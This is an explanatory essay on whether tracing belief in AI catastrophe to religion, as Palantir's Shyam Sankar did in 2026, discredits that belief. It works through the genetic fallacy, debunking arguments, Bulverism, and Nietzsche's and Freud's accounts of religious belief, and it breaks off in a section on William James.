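# Does a religious origin discredit belief in AI catastrophe? Debunking arguments and the genetic fallacy

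## What is claimed when belief in AI catastrophe is called a religion?

AI-risk belief is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many of its critics argue about what the machines can do and whether people will keep control of them. Others make the religion critique, the argument that AI-risk belief deserves less credence because it is a religion, resembles one, or descends from one.

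Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to government agencies and businesses, made this claim briefly on Fox News in September 2026. In remarks printed by Townhall (2026), he said that the dominant culture of the AI laboratories is effective altruism, which he called "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He said its followers had prophesied since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing", that AI would end humanity, and that their prophecies had "no rooting in a technical reality". He concluded that Americans should not take them at face value. He published an essay on the subject the same week and discussed it at greater length in a television interview on 11 October. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) contains the full interview.

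*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from *The Economist* published in the *Hindustan Times*, traces effective altruism to Oxford philosophers who wanted in the 2000s to make charitable giving more cost-effective. Many of the movement's adherents now think that anyone who wants to do good should try to stop AI from wiping out humanity. According to the leader, critics who call the movement cultish "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball".

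### The belief, and who held it in autumn 2026

Sankar was responding to the AI researchers Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, which *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes as the work that makes large models capable. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, backed him and put the probability that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent.

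Geoffrey Hinton, unlike Hubinger and Coxon, is a senior figure. He won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Ball's sceptical article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* adds two former Google DeepMind researchers. Bilal Chughtai feared that humanity might be running out of time to avoid catastrophic harm. Josh Engels worried more narrowly that current systems might not be well enough aligned with human aims to take part safely in improving themselves.

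People who believe in AI risk disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent expects humanity to survive, but still believes in AI risk because that chance is substantial by any ordinary standard. A critic who shows that the catastrophe will probably not happen has not contradicted this person's view.

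Belief in AI catastrophe also doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. According to Hindustan Times, effective altruists helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought people who understood the dangers should control the technology.

### Three uses of the word "religion"

Often the word only describes how a community behaves. The philosopher Émile P. Torres applies it in this way to a cluster of futurist movements, including effective altruism, that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named TESCREAL in 2023. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* Torres calls the cluster a "secular religion" and lists its parallels with Christian teaching: immortality, a paradise without suffering, and a kind of resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the quarrels inside the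 cluster to skirmishes between denominations. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used a harsher phrase, "apocalypse cult", after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sankar was also describing behavior when he told CBS that many AI researchers had taken up smoking to show one another how sure they were that AI would cure cancer. International Business Times Australia's *Palantir CTO Says AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking* notes that he named no one and gave no evidence.

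People dispute these descriptions. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL framework is polemical and leaves out many strands of AI's history. Ozy Brennan is a writer from the rationalist community, which is centred on a web forum that Yudkowsky founded and is closely tied to effective altruism. Brennan objects to sharing a label with Andreessen, who expects AI to matter roughly as much as the internet did, but also reports going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

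Even if the religious label is accurate, it doesn't change how likely the catastrophe is. Torres applies it both to people who warn of the danger and to accelerationists, who mostly think the danger is small. Torres also expects the attempt to build the future the movement promises to end in human extinction, so a person can call the movement a religion and still believe in AI risk. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, sees a structural likeness between talk of AI doom and older stories of apocalypse. But in a debate reported in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), she said her concern was how people articulate the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. Her position is compatible with that of Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, who insisted in the same debate that apocalyptic language is no ground for dismissing the risks.

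Someone who calls the belief a religion may also be arguing by induction that forecasts of AI catastrophe will probably fail because they resemble prophecies that failed. Sankar came close to this argument when he told CBS that "the doomsdayers have basically been wrong".

On this version of the religion critique, people believe in AI catastrophe because of a religious need or a religious inheritance, and a belief with that sort of cause lacks the justification its holders think it has. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how it was formed. Even if effective altruists behaved like everyone else, a critic could still maintain that their forecast came from a longing for God.

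Critics also trace belief in AI catastrophe to origins other than religion. Ball blames the AI industry, which he thinks has imposed the story on the public by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. Sankar has given more than one explanation. In an earlier interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, reported in La Razón's *Shyam Sankar, CTO de Palantir, dice que el pánico por la IA*, he said that secular people in Silicon Valley were filling the absence of God with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He also said that pessimism was a way to raise funds, because a company that says its product will put everyone out of work is telling investors to buy in or be ruined. Sankar's September 2026 essay, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, instead makes a political comparison, to Lenin's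 revolutionary vanguard.

These stories explain different things. A wish for investment might explain why a company advertises the danger of its own product, but it would not explain why an employee lies awake worrying about that danger.

### Genealogies and defeaters

In *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity*, Barker defines a genealogy as a causal-historical explanation of how someone came to hold a particular belief, or of how people come to hold beliefs of a certain type. Some genealogies undermine the beliefs they explain and others don't, and Barker illustrates the difference with two examples about breakfast.

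In both cases you seem to remember eating a durian, a tropical fruit, for breakfast, and you believe you ate one because of that memory. In the first case, a friend you trust tells you that she watched you eat it, so you conclude that eating the durian caused your memory. In the second, she tells you that she watched you take a drug called XX, which reliably causes short-term memory loss and vivid apparent memories of having eaten unusual fruit, so you conclude that the drug caused your memory.

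In both cases you learn your belief's genealogy. Learning about the durian doesn't undermine the belief, but learning about the drug leaves you with no right to hold it. So having a cause is not a defect in a belief, since the memory had a cause in the durian case too. Barker asks when and why learning a belief's genealogy takes away its justification, and philosophers have given competing answers.

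They do largely share a vocabulary, which Barker takes from the epistemologist John Pollock, for how beliefs lose their justification. A defeater is a belief that removes your justification for another belief. An undercutting defeater does this without giving you any reason to think the other belief false, while a rebutting defeater does it by giving you such a reason.

What you learn about XX is an undercutting defeater. It removes your reason for believing that you ate a durian this morning, though you may well have eaten one. If your friend had seen you eat only toast, her report would have been a rebutting defeater, because it would be evidence that you didn't eat a durian. Finding a durian husk in the kitchen bin would justify your belief again, whatever the drug had done to your memory.

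Under these definitions, a defeater is something you believe. The drug in your bloodstream does nothing to your justification until a friend you have reason to trust tells you about it. Similarly, a genealogy that nobody has reason to accept is not a defeater, so the history and psychology behind the religion critique need checking before anyone asks what they would prove.

Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* illustrates this distinction. Its writer considers the popular forms of effective altruism and its neighbouring movements a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and says the number of AI pessimists who belong to that world gives him a lot of pause. He trusts the believers less for this, but refuses to infer that AI is fine. President Trump, by contrast, denied the forecast itself in the same weeks. He called the warnings a hoax, according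 to The Free Press Journal, and told an audience in Los Angeles that the robots would not be taking over.

### What Sankar states and what he leaves out

Sankar's remarks fit the pattern of the drug case, with Sankar as the friend with news and a spiritual need in place of XX. In full, the argument would be roughly as follows.

1. AI researchers hold AI-risk belief because of effective altruism, which fills for them the place of God.
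2. A cause of that kind leads people to expect catastrophe whether or not catastrophe is likely.
3. The researchers have no other reasons strong enough to support the belief.
4. Therefore their belief is unjustified, and the public should not accept it on their authority.

Sankar is most explicit about the causal premise, the debunker's claim that a given process explains why people hold a belief. On Fox News he said that a religious or secular ideology "has taken over the minds of our researchers". On CBS he put the number of AI researchers in America at roughly 2,000 and said the vast majority share the worldview of effective altruism. His explanation, which alludes to Pascal, was that every human being has "a god-shaped hole" and that many of the people building AI have filled theirs with "the machine God of AGI".

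This genealogy traces the history of a culture. To explain why any one researcher holds the belief, it would also have to connect that researcher to the culture. Other critics have tried to do this for Coxon. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher himself, contends in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was a long-time believer in AI doom who had formed his opinion before he joined the laboratories, though Goertzel grants that the opinion seems heartfelt. Hinton's belief would need a separate explanation.

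Sankar also states his conclusion with some care in his CBS interview. He said that viewers who take Coxon to be a technically informed insider will hear "a scientific critique" and would be right to be quite panicked, but that once they understand it is "a theological critique", they can weigh it against the empirical facts. This offers viewers an undercutting defeater. They believed the warning because an expert gave it, and Sankar gives them a reason to stop counting it as expert testimony. The argument does not undercut Coxon's own belief, which does not rest on his own testimony. Elsewhere in the interview, Sankar also tries to rebut the forecast by asserting that humans are in control of AI and that it differs from earlier technology in degree, not in kind. Those assertions are about AI, and their truth does not depend on whether anyone in Silicon Valley felt the need for a god.

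The phrase "no rooting in a technical reality" is harder to interpret. It may mean that the belief did not grow out of technical knowledge, in which case it belongs to the causal premise. The remark that the prophecies began "before AI was a thing" fits that reading, although whether an early date counts against a forecast is a separate question. Or the phrase may mean that the technical facts known today give the belief no support. It then amounts to the claim that the researchers lack other good reasons, and assessing it requires examining the reasons they give.

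Sankar never states the epistemic premise, which is that a hunger for God, or membership of a movement like effective altruism, produces forecasts of doom whether or not they are true. This premise corresponds to what the friend tells you about the effects of XX. Words such as "cult" and "prophecies" suggest it to the listener. Without it, the argument goes directly from where a belief came from to what the belief is worth. Opponents of the argument mean this step when they speak of the genetic fallacy, the error of treating a claim's origin as settling its truth regardless of the reasons for it.

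## Is it a fallacy to judge a belief by its origin?

In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's popular history *The Story of Philosophy* for *The Nation* and complained that it was guilty throughout of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation". "Genetic" here refers to a thing's origin. Adler described the error as "the substitution of psychology for logic". On that description, a historian commits it by explaining what moved a thinker to hold a doctrine and treating the explanation as an assessment of the doctrine.

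Writers on logic often credit the name "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, whose textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* appeared in 1934. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) dates the name only to the 1920s or 1930s. The term first described the mistake of confusing a theory's logical structure with how scientists arrived at it. Its meaning then widened, and textbooks still disagree about it. Some apply it to any judgement of a belief based on its causes, favourable or unfavourable, while others apply it only to attempts to discredit a belief. Morris Engel's textbook takes the narrower view, but explains the fallacy by saying that "how an idea originated is irrelevant to its viability". Klement points out that this explanation would make it equally fallacious to praise an idea for its origin.

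### Discovery and justification

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, gave the charge of genetic fallacy its theoretical basis in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people assess the evidence for it. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, notes that Reichenbach introduced these terms but that the idea behind them is much older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the idea spread in the nineteenth century, as more theorists of science came to hold that researchers should test a hypothesis by its consequences. On that view, it makes no difference whether the hypothesis came from observation or from a dream.

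*The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) gives Reichenbach's own illustration of the distinction between discovery and justification. A physicist finds a new theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another, rearranged to show how the facts support it. Psychologists, sociologists and historians can study how the physicist found the theorem, but whether the facts support it is a question of logic. Wesley Salmon later defined the genetic fallacy as the error of treating matters of discovery as if they were matters of justification.

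The distinction may also have had a political purpose. Ward quotes the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach wanted a theory of science that would rule out any difference between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. If the validity of a hypothesis doesn't depend on the characteristics of the person who proposes it, it doesn't depend on whether that person is Jewish.

Causes can still be relevant to justification. In Larry Wright's example, which Ward repeats, a car's clunking noise causes the driver to believe that the car needs servicing, and it is also the driver's reason for believing it. *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht 2018) extends the work of Paul Hoyningen-Huene, who thinks the distinction is mainly useful for separating descriptive from normative perspectives. On that view, describing how people came to believe something is different from evaluating their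 belief. A debunker can still use the description as a premise, but needs another premise to connect it with the evaluation.

### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian apologist, attacked the same habit in a 1941 magazine essay, which he expanded in 1944 as "Bulverism". The website Fish Eaters reproduces the text. In his opening examples, recounted in an article from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a Freudian says that people who think Elizabeth I was a great queen do so because they have a mother-complex, and a Marxist attributes the opinion that economic freedom is a good thing to the class of the person who holds it.

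Lewis replies with an example. Suppose he does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank, and you suspect him of wishful thinking. You can find out whether he has the money only by working through the sum yourself, not by studying his psychology. His wishes become relevant only once you have found a mistake, when they may help to explain why he made it.

C. S. Lewis named this vice Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together greater than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he did not need to refute an opponent and could simply assume the opponent was wrong and explain his error.

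Lewis calls Bulverism "a truly democratic game" because both sides of any dispute can use it. Critics of Christianity told him that comfortable parsons had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in another world. He could answer that modern people have every reason to persuade themselves that nothing eternal supports the morality they reject. Both remarks may be accurate, but neither helps decide whether Christianity is true. Shyam Sankar's opponents could make the same kind of argument about him, since he is an executive at a company that sells AI software and so has a motive to think the danger is small.

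Lewis still thought that the causes of a belief can matter. Later in the essay he distinguishes ordinary causes, which are mindless events, from reasons, which he treats as a special kind of cause. He then says that a belief is worthless if it "can be accounted for entirely in terms of causes". (He used this principle to argue that human reason cannot be a product of nature.) Debunking arguments rely on a very similar principle. Unlike Bulver, who starts by assuming that the belief is false, a debunker can leave open whether it is true and argue that the people who hold it are not entitled to their confidence. A critic who assumes that AI will not cause a catastrophe, and then attributes the fear to a longing for God, is reasoning as Bulver did.

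### Two inferences that fail

It is a fallacy to infer that a belief is false from the way someone came to hold it. Klement argues that if you believe the cat is on the mat, whether you are right depends on where the cat is, not on whether you looked at the mat, imagined it, or were hit on the head. He also imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because she learns from a study that her constituents won't elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, just as her courage wouldn't have made it right if she had taken it at the cost of campaign donations.

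It is also a fallacy to dismiss an argument because of its origin when anyone can check the argument directly. The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry illustrates this in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. If you have the proof that there is no largest prime number in front of you, it makes no difference whether you came to believe it while drunk, because you had bet money on it, or because a Nazi taught you mathematics.

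He also gives a historical example. German scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer, and Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public. When Western governments considered bans much later, the tobacco industry pointed out that they would be following the Nazis. But the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and it would be the same if the Nazi party had never existed.

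In both of these cases the reader can consult a proof or a body of evidence, but people often have only someone's word to go on. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little credit because he is a liar, but his argument may still be valid, and listeners can check it without considering his character. Sankar's account of why researchers believe what they do, if true, is therefore relevant to how far to trust Jacob Coxon's word. It is not relevant to the arguments in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which a reader can examine without trusting either man.

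The reference chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines the fallacy as arguing for a conclusion "based solely on origin". The word "solely" excludes arguments that use the origin as one premise among several, and some of those arguments are good.

### When an origin is evidence

Klement offers a plain case of sound reasoning from a belief's origin to its truth. Someone with perfect eyesight looks at a mat in broad daylight from a few feet away and comes to believe that the cat is on it. Beliefs formed this way are almost always true, so anyone who learns how she formed hers can infer that the cat is probably there. Klement notes that you don't need any particular theory of knowledge to accept this.

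People rarely know exactly what caused a belief and usually have to guess. Klement is sure that Athens will host the 2004 Olympics, but can't remember where he learned it. He knows that he doesn't tend to pick up such beliefs at random. The best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or got it from some other reliable source, so he concludes that it is probably true. An argument of this kind infers that a belief is true from the fact that somebody holds it, because its truth, or a reliable source, best explains why they hold it.

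Klement thinks such arguments are more common than philosophers have noticed. Some people infer that there are objective moral truths from the wide agreement in people's moral intuitions. Others infer that the gospels describe a real life from the fact that whole communities have always taken them to. A rival explanation of the belief is the right reply to an argument of this form. If pressure to conform explains the tradition at least as well as its truth would, the argument from the tradition fails. Klement doesn't endorse that reply in the case of Christianity, and he stresses that even if it succeeds, it doesn't prove Christianity false. But the reply isn't fallacious, even though it looks very much like textbook examples of the genetic fallacy.

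Tim Mulgan has applied such a reply to philosophers. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any pleasant experience they wanted, and most philosophers think the example refutes the view that pleasure is all that makes a life good. Mulgan observes that many undergraduates are not convinced, and that few of them go on to graduate school. Professional philosophers may therefore agree partly because students who disagreed left the field, which would make their agreement weaker evidence about pleasure than it seems.

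Sankar's attack on Coxon's testimony is the same kind of reply, since it offers an alternative to the explanation that something Coxon saw in the laboratories frightened him. Offering an alternative is legitimate, but the mere possibility that it is true is not enough reason to reject the original explanation.

Boudry goes further than Klement and thinks the concept of the genetic fallacy is itself the problem. If a friend tells you that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from clinical delusions of persecution, you will rightly stop taking his suspicion seriously. Another example is the Ouija board, on which a glass moves from letter to letter and spells out messages while everyone touching it denies steering. Psychologists have found that people make tiny muscle movements without noticing, and that a group can coordinate these without knowing it. This explanation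 does not strictly rule out messages from the dead, but Boudry asks who would still take them seriously. He concedes that arguments from origins are never deductively valid, but claims that a belief's causal history becomes irrelevant only when you have "a rock-solid independent justification" for it.

A reader commenting on the essay objects that Boudry confuses truth with justification. The origin of a belief has no effect on whether it is true, whatever evidence anyone has, but it can affect whether a person is rational to hold it. The objection is correct about Boudry's wording but does not undermine most of his argument, because his examples still show how beliefs can lose their justification.

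His standard of rock-solid evidence is harder to defend. In both of his examples, the explanation eliminates the only evidence there was, the friend's word in one and the moving glass in the other. Suppose a technician finds a listening device in the friend's phone. That is far from a mathematical proof, since someone else may have planted the device, but the friend's illness no longer gives you much reason to dismiss what he says. Ordinary evidence is enough to make a belief's origin unimportant, as long as the evidence doesn't come from the suspect source. Most of the evidence for a contested forecast is neither a proof nor one man's word, so whether the forecast's origin matters will often depend on whether Boudry's threshold or this lower one is right.

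### Kahane's schema

Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) sets out the structure that good debunking arguments share. His simplest case is a person who decides whether to believe something by flipping a coin. The coin has no connection to the truth, so her belief is unjustified, at least after she learns how she formed it.

The example depends on the coin's failure to track the truth, not on its randomness. Kahane calls any process with this failing "off track", and most such processes are far from random. A doting mother believes that whatever her son does is admirable, and would believe it if he did the opposite. Self-interest, vanity and pessimism distort belief in similar ways. Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes a process off track, and Kahane relies on an intuitive understanding of the idea.

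With S for a person, p for the claim that S believes, and X for some process, the schema is as follows.

- **Causal premise:** X explains S's belief that p.
- **Epistemic premise:** X is an off-track process.
- **Conclusion:** S's belief that p is unjustified.

Kahane applies it to Karl Marx. Marx may have suffered from hidradenitis suppurativa, a very painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing, and some have speculated that his views on alienation came from it. Let S be Marx, let p be his theory of alienation, and let X be the disease. The epistemic premise seems true, because a skin disease is no guide to the condition of the working class. But Kahane thinks it would be absurd to suppose that the diagnosis alone, if correct, casts doubt on the theory. Marx gave reasons for his claims, and a critic has to find flaws in those reasons. The diagnosis threatens Marx's own belief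 only if the causal premise is true in a demanding sense, for which Kahane states two conditions.

One condition is that the belief must come from the off-track process alone, with no contribution from a process that tracks the truth. A full explanation of any belief will mention many things that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a more talented musician, he might never have taken an interest in physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but that is no reason to doubt his belief. Likewise, the disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe, in which case it would help explain his belief without debunking it. Lewis sets a similar condition with the word "entirely". If an AI researcher first heard about extinction at a meeting of effective altruists but came to believe in it because of what she learned about the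 systems, her belief isn't debunked by where she first heard of it.

To meet the other condition, a debunker has to rule out that the believer later came to hold the belief for good reasons. Suppose the disease produced Marx's belief with no help from evidence. The belief might then have led him to look for good reasons, find some, and hold it because of them from then on. Kahane calls this post hoc justification, and it makes the belief respectable despite its origin. In post hoc rationalisation, by contrast, the off-track influence also shapes the justification. Marx would be rationalising if the self-loathing that produced his belief also made weak arguments for it look strong to him.

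A belief that rests on reasons can look the same from the outside as one that is merely defended with them, because in both cases the person can recite reasons. The doting mother suggests a way to tell them apart, which is to ask what would have happened if the reasons had turned out differently. She would have found something to admire anyway, whereas a person whose belief has come to rest on reasons will become less confident when one of them fails.

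Kahane considers the objection that the reasons Marx gave might be good ones even if off-track influences shaped them, so his critics ought to engage with them directly. He replies that this confuses whether someone's belief is justified with whether it could be. A defence lawyer might persuade herself of her client's innocence because she is paid to, and also find a sound alibi. If the fee explains her belief, it is unjustified, but a juror who checks the alibi is justified in believing the client innocent. Likewise, debunking Marx's belief would not undermine the belief of a healthy reader who had studied his arguments and found them good.

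In ethics, Kahane observes, reasons run out at some point and people have to appeal to intuition. It is hard to see, for example, what further principle could support the belief that pain is bad in itself. If a debunker explained away an intuition of that kind, the belief could be left with no support, actual or potential. Belief in AI risk is different because it is about what will happen, and people have offered arguments for it. But some of those arguments also rest on hunches, such as how a mind unlike ours would behave, and debunking is more of a threat to them there.

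Kahane criticizes debunkers for seldom establishing their causal premises. Some, he complains, propose a surprising hypothesis about the source of a view, treat it as settled, and then declare the view thoroughly discredited. One of his examples is close in form to the religion critique. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer suggests that people may hold their views on abortion, suicide and euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years. Kahane calls historical explanations of this kind, including Nietzsche's, sketchy speculations at best. He does not demand certainty, though, and says it might be enough to show that the off-track explanation is significantly more plausible than the alternative, that the belief came from a process that tracks the truth.

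### Unsupported, not refuted

Even if a debunker meets all these demands, the result is an undercutting defeater, not a rebutting one. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative".

Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that p is true. You ask a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, and it answers yes. That answer was as likely if p was false as if p was true, so you should still think the chance is 30 per cent. If a friend's certainty about p had raised your estimate, and you then learn that he got it from the ball, you should return to 30 per cent rather than drop to zero.

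A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the process that produced it is wrong more often than right. Klement calls such a process "anti-reliable". If the ball gave the wrong answer nine times out of ten, a yes would be evidence against p, and your confidence in p should fall from 30 per cent to about 5. But anti-reliable processes are rare. Klement's examples are teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions. Wishful thinking is not anti-reliable, since what people wish for is sometimes true. Sankar's appeal to the failures of past doomsayers would count against the forecast itself only if it supported the claim that the forecast came from an anti-reliable process, not merely an unreliable one.

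Boudry's examples seem to refute the beliefs they explain, and the same arithmetic explains why. If your friend believes the CIA is tapping his phone because he is deluded, his saying so gives you no reason to think it true, and you return to your earlier estimate of the chance of a tap. For most people's friends that chance is tiny, so the tap probably isn't real. A successful debunking of belief in AI risk would likewise return people to the probability they would otherwise assign to it, and the critic would need a separate argument that this probability is low.

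Kahane adds that debunking explanations can apply to both sides of a dispute at once. Singer traces other people's moral views to Christianity, but Nietzsche would have regarded Singer's own utilitarianism as a leftover of Christian morality. Kahane advises anyone who cites an off-track influence on an opponent to make sure first that a similar influence did not shape their own view.

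## What did explaining the origins of religion show about religious belief?

The thinkers who explained the origins of religion made very different claims about what their explanations showed, and some claimed much less than their reputations suggest. These differences matter when a critic calls AI-risk belief a religion, because the critic usually leaves the audience to draw the conclusion. Many listeners have picked up the idea that religious beliefs come from human needs and that psychology has explained them away, so they take the label to mean that the belief is baseless.

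### Nietzsche on refutation by history

Nietzsche makes the boldest claim in section 95 of *Daybreak* (1881), titled "Historical refutation as the definitive refutation". Atheists once tried to prove that there is no God, he writes, but now they show how the belief in God could arise and how it gained its importance. He concludes that "a counter-proof that there is no God thereby becomes superfluous". With the older method, an atheist who had refuted every proof of God's existence still had to wonder whether somebody would produce a better one.

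Historical explanations of belief in God are meant to give people a reason to stop waiting for a better proof. If people had believed because of the proofs, the failure of one would be a reason to look for another. But if they believed for some other reason and added the proofs later, nobody has much reason to expect that a good one will turn up.

Section 62 is a small example of such a history. In it, Nietzsche explains how someone could mistake his own opinion for a revelation. He says that a person who already believes in revelation hits on an idea that seems to explain the whole universe. The idea makes him so happy that he doesn't dare to think he invented it, so he credits his god. This might explain why founders of religions are so certain, but it doesn't show whether their ideas are true, since a physicist could feel the same joy about a correct theory.

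The argument in section 95 has a similar limit. It works only if belief in God has no support except the process the historian has described, as in Maarten Boudry's Ouija board example. It doesn't answer an independent argument for God, such as one about why there is a universe at all. Nietzsche guessed that ten to twenty million Europeans no longer believed in God. They already thought God's existence improbable, so the history would have felt to them like a refutation.

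Six years later, he warned against a similar inference about morality. In section 345 of *The Gay Science*, added in 1887, he complains about historians of morals who expose people's foolish opinions about where their morality came from and then think they have criticised the morality itself. He compares morality to a medicine, which helps or fails to help a patient regardless of what the patient believes about medicine. Even if a morality grew out of an error, he says, discovering this would not begin to answer the question of its value.

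The two sections are compatible, because belief in God is a claim about what exists, whereas a morality is a way of living that people can judge by what it does for them. But section 345 also applies to Nietzsche's own history of morals, *On the Genealogy of Morals*, which Srinivasan (2015) calls the most famous sceptical genealogy in *The Archimedean Urge*. The book traces Christian morality to the resentment of slaves, the relation between debtors and creditors, and the priests' desire to dominate. By the standard of section 345, that history can prepare a criticism of Christian morality but can't replace one.

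Belief in AI risk is about what will happen, so it should be compared with belief in God. Proposals to regulate or halt AI development are more like the medicine, because they could be good policy even if an error first led people to think of them.

### Freud on illusions

In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud traces religion to the helplessness of children. A small child finds protection first in its mother and then in its father, who is stronger and whom the child also fears. As people grow up, they discover that they will always need protection against powers they don't understand, so they give those powers the father's features. They fear the gods they have created and try to win them over, but also rely on them for protection. Believing in a kindly providence calms their fear of life's dangers. They also believe that a moral order in the universe ensures justice, if not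 in this life then after death.

Freud calls beliefs of this kind illusions, meaning that people hold them largely because they fulfil a wish. Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung was an error but not an illusion, because no wish lay behind it. Columbus's belief that he had found a new sea route to India was an illusion, because he obviously wished it to be true. An illusion can also be true. A poor girl may have the illusion that a prince will come and marry her, and Freud remarks that this has occasionally happened. He thinks a few religious doctrines are so improbable that they resemble delusions, but he says that nobody can prove or refute most of them, and that judging their truth is outside the scope of his enquiry.

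He still thinks the discovery should change people's attitude to religion. He says it would be very nice if there were a God who looked after us and a life to come, but it is odd that all this is exactly what we would wish for. It would be odder still, he adds, if our ignorant ancestors had solved such difficult riddles. The argument assumes that nothing connects the wish with the truth, so the two could match only by luck. Many believers would reject that assumption.

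Freud examines the evidence for religious doctrines before calling them illusions, although C. S. Lewis used a Freudian as an example of someone who explains a belief without first checking it. Freud has already described the longing for a father when he asks what evidence supports the doctrines and compares them with a geography lesson. Schoolchildren learn that the town of Konstanz lies on the Bodensee (Lake Constance), and anyone who doubts it can go and look. For religious doctrines, he finds that people offer the belief of their ancestors, proofs handed down from the same ancestors, and a prohibition on asking whether the doctrines are true. He judges this evidence worthless before attributing the doctrines' strength to the strength of the wishes behind them. He also says that his case against the truth of religion did not need psychoanalysis, since others had made that case long before.

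A critic who followed Freud's example would therefore examine the arguments for AI risk and call the belief an illusion only after finding them inadequate. Shyam Sankar asserts that the forecasts have no technical basis, but he can't use the longing for God as evidence for this, because the longing is supposed to explain why people believe without evidence.

### Leiter's reconstruction

Leiter (2005), in *The Hermeneutics of Suspicion*, defends Freud and Nietzsche, along with Karl Marx, as thinkers who identified the real causes of people's conscious beliefs. The title phrase comes from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who called the three a school of suspicion. One of Leiter's examples is the belief that an inheritance tax is immoral. A Marxist would say that people believe this because their believing it serves the interests of the ruling classes.

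Leiter (2003), in *The Relevance of Motives, or the Hermeneutics of Suspicion*, uses an example that Edmund Gettier published in 1963 to show why a correct explanation of a belief should make anyone suspicious of it. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones will get it and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but his belief doesn't seem to count as knowledge.

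Leiter reads Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as offering new accounts of what causes our beliefs, which show that the causes are of the wrong sort. He thinks the wrong sort of cause gives us reason to be suspicious of a belief, "nothing more", and that the belief might still be true.

The example does not quite support the lesson. Smith's evidence does cause his belief, and he is justified in holding it, but the evidence is about Jones and has no connection with the fact about Smith that makes the belief true. So the case shows how someone can lack knowledge, while a debunker usually wants to show that the believer lacks justification. To show that, Leiter's critics of religion would have to establish that wishes or resentments are unreliable causes of belief, and the believer would have to learn this. The argument would then be an instance of Guy Kahane's schema, and its conclusion would be weaker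 than the one in section 95 of *Daybreak*.

Some religious readers think even this is too much. *Learning from the Masters of Suspicion*, a review in First Things, agrees that Freud, Marx and Nietzsche ask how people come to make religious claims, not whether the claims are true, and calls them "theologians of original sin". *Suspicion and Faith* separates scepticism, which attacks the truth of a belief or the evidence for it, from suspicion, which asks what motives lead people to the belief and how they use it. For example, talk about justice may hide a desire for revenge. A believer can accept such a diagnosis, repent of the motive and keep the belief. This reading suits people who want to learn from Freud without giving up their faith, but it underrates him, since he says explicitly that discovering the motives behind religion changes how we should regard its claims.

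### James on roots and fruits

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, had answered an earlier version of the argument in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). Medical writers of his time explained saints' experiences as symptoms of illness. They attributed Saint Paul's vision on the road to Damascus to an epileptic discharge in the brain, and called Saint Teresa a hysteric. James named this habit "medical materialism".

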